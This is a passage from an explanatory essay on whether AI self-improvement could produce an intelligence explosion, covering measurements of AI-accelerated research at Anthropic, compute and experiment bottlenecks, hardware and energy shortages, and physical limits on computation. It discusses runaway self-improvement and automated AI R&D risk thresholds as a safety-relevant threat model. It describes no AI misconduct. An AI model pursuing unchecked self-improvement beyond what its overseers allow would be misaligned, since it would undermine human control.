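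Thorstad also doubts that more computing makes machines proportionately more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would accept. The Princeton CITP blog post applies the chess record to self-improvement. If the ability to design machines grows only as the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. Each doubling then takes almost twice as long as the one before, so f approaches 2. If f were exactly 2 and the first doubling took two years, ten doublings would take 2,046 years.

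The chess evidence depends on the scale used to measure skill, however. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it isn't clear which scale suits design ability. This is also a problem for Chalmers, who concedes that his argument would fail on some scales. The growth equation avoids the problem if A stands for efficiency, because when an AI researcher becomes twice as efficient, the same resources can run two of them, whether or not either is more intelligent.

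Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* comes closest to the central question. Bostrom supposes that machine capacity doubles every 18 months under constant design effort, and that design effort then grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence. In the growth equation, the first assumption sets b to 0 and the second sets a to 1. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, so b must be above 0. That is a good objection to Bostrom's numbers, but growth slows only if b is also greater than a.

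Yudkowsky had already argued that b is unlikely to be so large. The dispute is over what he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve its hardware and programs. If a were 1 and difficulty rose fast enough to cancel it, a fixed number of human engineers would have improved chips only linearly. The number wasn't fixed, but research effort rose 18-fold while transistor counts rose about two-million-fold, so difficulty seems to have risen much more slowly than that. Yudkowsky adds that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to improve just as AI took over the work.

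The value of a is harder to judge because chip engineers never got better brains from their work. Yudkowsky expects it to be high. Ten chimpanzees can't replace one human researcher, so he thinks faster, larger or better-designed minds should add more than extra minds of the same kind. Solomonoff agreed, and preferred one mind with the expertise of two people to two experts working together. The economist Robin Hanson distrusted such reasoning and preferred to extend measured trends. Yudkowsky replied that a trend measured on human engineers can't be expected to hold for minds a million times faster, which would live through the time from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours. He conceded that his own model gave only vague, qualitative predictions.

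Feedback can also pass between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In this model, automating research can offset diminishing returns, so one technology whose *b* is greater than its *a* need not hold back the whole network.

Yudkowsky grants that difficulty might rise sharply at some later point, but he expects AI to make large gains before then. Those gains would be enough for the weak reading. The strong reading needs the feedback to continue over far more doublings, and evidence from the first few can't show that it will. If f settled at 1.2, so that each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the one before, a hundred doublings from a two-year start would take more than 800 million years.

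## What measurements say about the strength of the feedback

Self-improvement speeds up only if better AI adds to research faster than the research gets harder. When Good and Solomonoff wrote, nobody could measure either effect. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the work at AI companies for economists and outside evaluators to try measuring them. Their estimates have to combine three quantities: how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms and more computing, how much research that added capability contributes, and how much improvement the added research produces. An error in any of them affects the final estimate.

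### One gain on four scales

Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion by citing Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing brought linear gains. None of the programs they studied did research on its own successor, so the findings are not much of a test of self-improvement. But today's general-purpose AI shows a similar pattern.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a common measure of AI ability. The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the score rises in nearly a straight line as the computing used for training grows exponentially. They estimate that ten times the computing adds about 15 points.

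Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. On the same estimate, that gain equals about a twelvefold increase in effective compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* measures progress in "GPTs", each a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so the same gain is about a third of a GPT. For mathematical convenience, Cunningham and colleagues also define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes the same gain a nine-million-fold increase in capability.

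Whether self-improvement fades or explodes therefore depends on how much research each step adds, not on whether progress appears as a straight line on the index or as exponential growth in effective compute. If every extra point raised research output by a large enough percentage, the points would come faster and faster, even though each one took the same multiple of computing. The choice of scale cancels out in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because a new scale that doubles the measured response of ability to better algorithms also halves the measured response of research to ability.

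### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing used for training, headcount and AI use. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says Anthropic commissioned the report, but METR says it took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

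Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The public part of the evidence is a trend in Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

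This result again depends on the scale. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, which is meaningful only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If the points are spaced differently, the same test results can show almost no acceleration or a near tripling of the rate of progress.

The measured acceleration also depends on which models are compared, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make its later pace look more impressive.

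*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but they subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, this would mean it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

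Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including the reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's earlier public statement leaned toward understatement, though Salvaggio notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, which might seem a reason to exaggerate. In August Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while one indicator in the private version of the same report implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models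 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even a firm doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself. A good new tool can make every researcher faster once, and progress then continues at a higher but constant rate. Data from newer, unreleased models made METR think a lasting change was more plausible than a one-time jump, but a self-sustaining loop requires the rate to keep rising.

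### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic has also reported more dramatic figures. In May 2026 it said that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's software. Each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

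None of this contradicts a twofold acceleration, because code, personal productivity and better models are different stages of the process. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate productivity from the amount of code produced. If coding was half of a researcher's work and the two halves count equally, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reader objected that easier coding had let his team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

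Measuring productivity directly is also difficult. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, while Anthropic researchers reported roughly a fourfold gain from the model Claude Mythos Preview. People may overestimate their own gains, since a METR trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Newer trials probably underestimate the gain. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that more programmers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI.

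Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Capability depends on training computing as well as algorithms, so doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone would require them to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

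The result is close to the 12 from the staff polls, though both numbers are too rough for the match to mean much. Cotra takes the result as a sign that AI is already speeding researchers up enormously and that the effect could compound very quickly. But in the same calculation, a tenfold gain in researchers' speed only doubles the pace of progress.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and the amount of computing stayed fixed. In their model it does if

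return to research × response of research to ability × response of ability to algorithms > 1

Each factor compares percentage changes. Research effort (people and experiments) and the efficiency of algorithms are both estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so a 1% rise in effort has gone with a 1% rise in efficiency, and the first factor is 1. The third is 6.5, from the straight line between the ECI and the logarithm of computing. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

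To estimate how close the loop is to this threshold, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. By this estimate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. Research effort would have had to grow about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

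The average is probably below 9%, because the economists think the staff overestimated their gains and people's work is only part of research effort. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. But an average doesn't show any trend, and the economists expect the latest points to have added more than the earlier ones.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The following table varies only that rate and keeps their other values.

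| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, from 2026, includes improvements made after the main training. If it is right, 9% per point is already enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

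Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, is more pessimistic in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". His chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but by their own numbers the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. If the other two factors stay at their values, Naam's range means that each ECI point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, or 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points. That would fit the lower answers in METR's survey, but it is far below what Anthropic's staff report.

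An estimate of this kind works only if both responses use the same scale over the same range of models, because the index's points have no natural size. The 6.5 also comes from a fitted line, but developers have published little about their training computing since 2024. If newer models depart from that line, the threshold changes. Naam argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment six weeks later weakens that point. He had allowed for such a surprise, noting that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

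Research on full automation gives more support to acceleration. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect AI progress to speed up as AI gets closer to doing all AI research. Once it does, how much each index point helps a human researcher no longer matters, because more efficient algorithms directly increase the number of AI researchers. If experiments don't hold them back, the loop then sustains itself whenever the return to research is above 1. The returns in the table run from 0.83 to 2.1, so acceleration is plausible but far from certain. The calculation omits gains in the AI researchers' intelligence, which would strengthen the loop.

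Most laboratories have not yet reached that stage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models it by treating research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of them only by humans. More efficient AI lets more copies work on the tasks AI can already do, while more capable AI shortens the list of human-only tasks. Extra copies alone can't remove the bottleneck, because the research still has to wait for the human-only tasks.

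Revenue adds a slower loop, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make better AI. As in the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, a software loop that is too weak alone might still be strong enough when combined with this one. But that growth would need new chips, so it could go no faster than factories supplied them.

### The dispute over experiments

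AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has fewer chips for experiments. This could stop the acceleration, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If a firm responds by using 2% more computing per employee, σ is 2. σ is 0 if the firm doesn't change the mix, just as a bicycle maker uses two wheels per frame whatever wheels cost. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

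The value of σ matters a lot when one input grows and the other doesn't. In the standard formula with researchers and computing weighted equally, multiplying only the researchers by 100 raises research effort about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and slightly less than twofold if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would only double research effort.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing used for training, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They checked how computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

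In their first version, the input is computing. Its price fell steeply compared with wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means computing and labor are good substitutes and an acceleration from software alone is possible. For example, researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or run smaller ones.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding researchers would not help without more large experiments. Acceleration would then require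 research to get so much easier as algorithms improve that a constant number of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

The two versions disagree because they count the same computing in different units. The first is closer to the truth if ideas that work in a small model usually work in a large one, and the second is closer if researchers have to test each idea at nearly full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that some algorithmic improvements help large models more than small ones, which favours the second version.

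The data can't settle the matter because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments made up 90% of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024. Using a different share would not affect σ if the share were constant, but a share that rose or fell over the decade could change σ a good deal.

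AI might also ease the bottleneck by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this skill in their model but hold it fixed. So far, AI may have increased the demand for experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. Lorica reports that METR still found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

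### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to building AI, but expects some of the gain from each round of improvement to be lost. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says that a runaway loop requires that models keep improving themselves, that each new model bring larger gains than the last, and that friction not build up along the way. He doubts that all three conditions will hold.

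Lambert's first reason is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. The best human researchers make many ideas work together, and they have to improve one of a model's abilities without damaging others. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also expects that the more agents a company assigns to a problem, the more they will repeat each other's work.

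Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Linear progress on the ECI would not be a slowdown, because a straight line there already represents exponential growth in effective compute. If METR's result is right, that line has bent upward. But METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks with easily graded answers, where Lambert expects AI to do well. The acceleration is therefore evidence against his forecast for those tasks, but it doesn't settle whether broader research ability is speeding up too.

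Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a gap could produce a "growth spurt". Suppose AI is good at improving the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips, but poor at inventing new kinds of model. If those programs already use half of what the chips can do, AI can at most double their efficiency. Progress might speed up for a year or two and then slow again, unless AI had by then learned to invent new kinds of model. A feedback loop measured above the threshold today could therefore fall below it once the parts that are easiest to automate have little room left for improvement.

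## How much computing resources and physics allow

Even a self-sustaining feedback loop needs computers, and computers need money, electricity, factories and raw matter. Growth would reach the limits on these at very different times. In 2026 builders already can't finish data centres as fast as AI companies want them. The physical limits are between about twenty and more than a hundred doublings away.

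### The shortages of 2026

The scarcest part of an AI data centre keeps changing. In *The AI Bullwhip*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) dates the shortage of AI chips to 2023, when renting one Nvidia H100 could cost more than $9 an hour. Memory ran short in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025 and hard disks in 2026. Data centres now cost about $20 billion per gigawatt of power, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

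Earlier shortages continue when new ones start. In June, eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) still listed memory and packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory) as growing bottlenecks. In October, research firms at a chip-industry trade fair said investment in American AI data centres was still accelerating. They saw four obstacles to turning that money into working computers: power and the grid, the speed of construction, immature technology, and funding (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* (Killian, 2026) adds a shortage of skilled construction workers.

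Of these limits, electricity delivered to a finished building will probably constrain growth first, because a company with the money and the chips still can't run the chips without power. Chip factories are likely to be the next limit, since a new one takes years to build.

A rough calculation suggests that electricity and money could soon limit growth in AI computing. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3%, with room for perhaps a hundredfold rise. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so a hundredfold rise would take AI from about 3.5 to 10 gigawatts up to 350 to 1,000. At $20 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost $7 trillion to $20 trillion. Spending on AI hardware has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold rise takes about five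 years. Rising spending is therefore likely to be the first source of growth in effective compute to run out, even if chips and algorithms keep improving.

Data may run short too. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI models are growing faster than the supply of new human writing, and cite a forecast of a shortage within this decade. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse. But it can spend extra computing on each answer and learn from the best ones, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself. If this works broadly, AI companies can make up for missing data with more computing, which would require still more electricity and chips.

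Waiting for physical experiments could slow other work besides chipmaking. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if AI needs new scientific concepts to keep improving, its progress could slow to the pace of empirical science. In *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates*, Epoch AI's researchers find it plausible that automated AI research would soon produce AIs far better than human experts, but they are less sure that a lack of expert workers is the main thing holding back other technologies.

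### When software outruns its hardware

Many models of self-improvement assume that hardware keeps up with whatever the software can do. Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, examines what happens when it doesn't. He uses two milestones: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is broadly competent across many tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which does much better on the same tasks. His measure of spare capacity is the physical headroom at the moment when software first becomes good enough for AGI:

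headroom = computing available ÷ computing needed to run AGI

A headroom of 8 means the world has enough computers to run eight copies of the new system at once. If the headroom is below 1, the design exists but nobody has enough computers to run it.

In Burtsev's example, ASI needs 100 times as much computing as AGI, and the available computing grows about 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.25). With no hardware limit, the software would take 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI.

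| Headroom | What happens in the model | Time from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Hardware stays ahead throughout | 11.8 years |
| 2 | Hardware falls behind between AGI and ASI | 15.6 years |
| 0.75 | Hardware is already too scarce for AGI, which arrives 1.2 years late | 18.4 years |

The longer times follow from the growth rate. With a headroom of 2, for example, computing has to grow another 50-fold before anyone can run ASI, and at 28% a year this takes 15.6 years.

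Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not as estimates. They understate how fast computing has grown recently. Better chips and bigger budgets together have increased it about 3.75-fold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes three and a half years.

Hardware matters most when software improves fastest. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, the software goes from AGI to ASI in about five months. Even with a headroom of 8, computing still has to grow 12.5-fold, which takes ten years at his growth rate and almost two years at the recent one. A software explosion could therefore produce designs that nobody can run for some time.

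In the model, hardware limits which systems people can run, but the software keeps improving regardless. This probably understates the problem, because a company can't use a system for research if it can't run it. A shortage of computers would therefore likely slow software improvement too.

### Three feedback loops

AI could also help remove the hardware shortage. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its software, improves chip technology, or produces more chips. For each loop, they estimate how long a round takes, how likely progress is to keep accelerating, and how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

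| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 10^5 on Earth, and another 10^9 with all the Sun's energy |

The slowest loop, chip production, is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build and run everything that goes into a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster still. Software progress isn't guaranteed to accelerate, because doubling research effort may not double the efficiency of algorithms. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and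 90% for all three loops. These estimates don't account for wars, regulation and other human obstacles.

The delays limit how fast each loop can go. In Burtsev's model, a gain in research ability produces a further gain, R times as large, after a delay. Gains can't grow faster than R-fold per delay, however much effort goes into research. If R is 2, gains could double every three months in software, but only every few years when each round needs a new factory.

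The delays might shrink as AI improves. Fruit flies can double their numbers, brains included, within days, which shows that information-processing hardware can multiply very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and a machine that can might take longer to build. Forethought's researchers think it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so.

They also consider a "bumpy" future in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Progress would speed up again only after AI had expanded the supply of chips. People living through the slowdown could mistake it for the end of self-improvement.

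### Where the estimates of room come from

Forethought bases its software estimate on human learning. It assumes that a person's brain does about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10^29 for its training. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 100,000. The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner, since people spend little of their time studying and evolution had to work with living cells. Forethought allows another factor of 10^4 to 10^10 for this, for a total of 10^9 to 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle. This is the least certain of the estimates. It assumes that one operation in an AI is worth about as much as one in a brain, and its range covers a factor of a million.

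The chip estimate is based on energy efficiency. Current chips do about 10^13 arithmetic operations per joule, and the physical limit for ordinary computing is about 3 × 10^19. That leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, which Forethought rounds down to 10^6. The present kind of chip seems able to improve only about 200-fold.

Chip production is limited by the energy available to run the chips. AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Together, these could increase the energy available for AI about 300,000-fold. But this would take most of the sunlight that reaches the ground, and people would surely object long before then. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would add another factor of a billion.

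Together the three loops allow growth by a factor of about 10^23 using energy captured on Earth, and 10^32 using the whole Sun. The larger factor is about 106 doublings, which would take 213 years at the Moore's-law rate of one doubling every two years. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, and at that rate the same growth would take 32 years.

Software alone leaves a lot of room for improvement. If the trend that Cunningham and colleagues found held so far beyond the data, a 10^12-fold improvement in software would add 180 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, eleven times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

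### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The limit on energy efficiency comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer. In 1961 he showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The information in an erased bit can't vanish, so it moves from the computer's memory into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought assumes that one low-precision arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

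There are two ways around this figure. A colder computer needs less energy for each erasure, though cooling it also takes energy. A computer could also avoid erasing anything. A NOT operation, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because it can be undone. An AND operation loses information, because its output is 0 for three different pairs of inputs. The computer scientist Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in steps that can be undone. Such "reversible" computers have no minimum energy requirement in principle, but real ones make errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits.

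### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how fast any computer can work, reversible or not. To do one step, some part of the machine has to change from one state to a clearly different one. Quantum mechanics requires this to take at least πħ/2E seconds, where E is the energy available and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore do at most

2E/πħ operations per second

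In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that turns all its mass into energy for computing. Using E = mc², he found that it could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each processor then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

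Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. His formula, mc²/h, where h is the Planck constant, gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's figure is based on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin and is exactly four times as large.

Nobody could use a computer that ran at this limit. Its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the computer made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting its errors would take about as much power as the Sun puts out.

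A kilogram of ordinary matter can perform at most about 10^40 operations per second. Lloyd gets this figure by assuming that each of its 10^25 atomic nuclei stores one bit and that each bit changes 10^15 times a second. Sandberg explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that molecules can't go faster because, above about 10^15 changes a second, each change takes more energy than breaking the molecule's bonds.

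The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a system of a given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 10^42 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is much lower, at about 2 × 10^31 bits, and a machine with one bit per nucleus would hold about 10^25. Because the bound is finite, a computer of a given size and energy can hold only a finite number of different designs.

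### How many doublings remain

Today's AI chips, with their circuit boards, do very roughly 10^15 operations a second per kilogram. Lloyd's limit is 5.4 × 10^35 times higher. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio is about 119, so speed per kilogram would have to double about 119 times to reach the limit.

| Limit | Today | At the limit | Doublings | Years at Moore's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, at room temperature | 10^13 operations per joule | 3 × 10^19 | 21½ | 43 |
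| Ordinary matter | 10^15 operations per second per kilogram | 10^40 | 83 | 166 |
| Lloyd | 10^15 operations per second per kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | 119 | about 240 |

Lloyd made a similar calculation for the slower computers of 2000 and got 250 years. He called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and thought it highly unlikely to last that long.

Large errors in these limits hardly change the dates. An arithmetic operation on a chip takes perhaps a thousand of the simple logical steps that Lloyd counts, but this difference removes only ten doublings, or twenty years. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity restricts a one-kilogram quantum computer that works one step at a time to 10^42 operations a second. That limit is about 500 million times lower than Lloyd's, yet it would end Moore's law only 58 years sooner. Similarly, a physical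 discovery that raised the limit a million times would extend Moore's law by just 40 years.

Growth will probably slow well before these dates. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves, which assume that growth must level off, to historical data on computing per dollar. His middle estimate was that it could still improve by a factor of about 10^20, and he found a 95% chance of at least another 100,000-fold improvement. This is weaker evidence than the physics, because a fitted curve doesn't show which technology will deliver the gains.

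### Why no exponential can last

Once every kilogram computes as fast as physics allows, the only way to grow is to use more kilograms. An AI could spread through space for this, but not faster than light. After t years it could have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, and the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius:

volume = (4/3) × π × t³ cubic light-years

When t doubles, the volume grows eightfold. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of the expansion, the AI's space could grow eightfold, and its matter by about the same factor if matter is spread evenly. Moore-style growth over the same thousand years would require a factor of 2^500, or about 10^150.

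The volume doubles each time the travel time t grows by 26%, so each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before. After about eight years of travel, the next doubling takes more than two years. Feedback and ingenuity can't change this, because exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. Long before that, distance would slow communication within the system. A computer surrounding the Sun at the Earth's distance would take 17 minutes to send a signal from one side to the other, so it would behave more like a large population of thinkers than a single fast one.

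Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated in 2002 how much computing all the matter within reach could have done since the Big Bang. The maximum number of operations is roughly

(t/t_P)²

where t is the age of the universe and t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^−44 seconds. One factor of t is there because the computation has had longer to run, and the other because more galaxies have come into view. The answer is about 10^120 operations, give or take a factor of ten or so, on about 10^90 bits. By Lloyd's generous estimate, all the computers people had built up to then had done about 10^31. If that total had kept doubling every two years, it would have reached 10^120 in about 590 years.

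The future supply of energy is also limited. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman showed that the accelerating expansion of the universe puts most matter permanently out of reach. Galaxies beyond a certain distance recede faster than light. A machine that left today could travel at most halfway to that boundary if it had to send energy home, and the expansion would weaken the energy on its way back. A civilisation could therefore collect only about 1/64 of the energy now inside the boundary.

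The same expansion fills space with faint radiation, so no computer can get colder than a certain temperature without spending energy on cooling. Krauss and Starkman divided the collectable energy by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at that temperature and got 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole future. They concluded that Moore's law can't last more than 600 years for any civilisation. Their result assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating at a steady rate. If it slowed down, more matter would stay within reach, but the volume light can reach would still grow only as the cube of time.

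These limits leave plenty of room for the weak reading. By Forethought's estimate, a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, the same power at room temperature would support 600,000 times as much computing. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, also regards the physical limits as certain but distant, and suspects that the nature of the problems may be a bigger obstacle. Computers have solved checkers, for example, so more intelligence could not improve their play, but most of what people want from AI is far from that point.

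If Lloyd's and Krauss and Starkman's figures are even roughly right, a self-improving AI can do something like 10^120 operations in total, however good it becomes at improving itself. It would have to search every possible intelligent design within that limit, and testing a single design takes a great many operations.

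## How many designs there are, and how far trying them all could get

If a self-improving AI spent all of those 10^120 operations trying designs one at a time, it could get through only the designs that fit in about 50 characters of text.

### Infinitely many minds on paper

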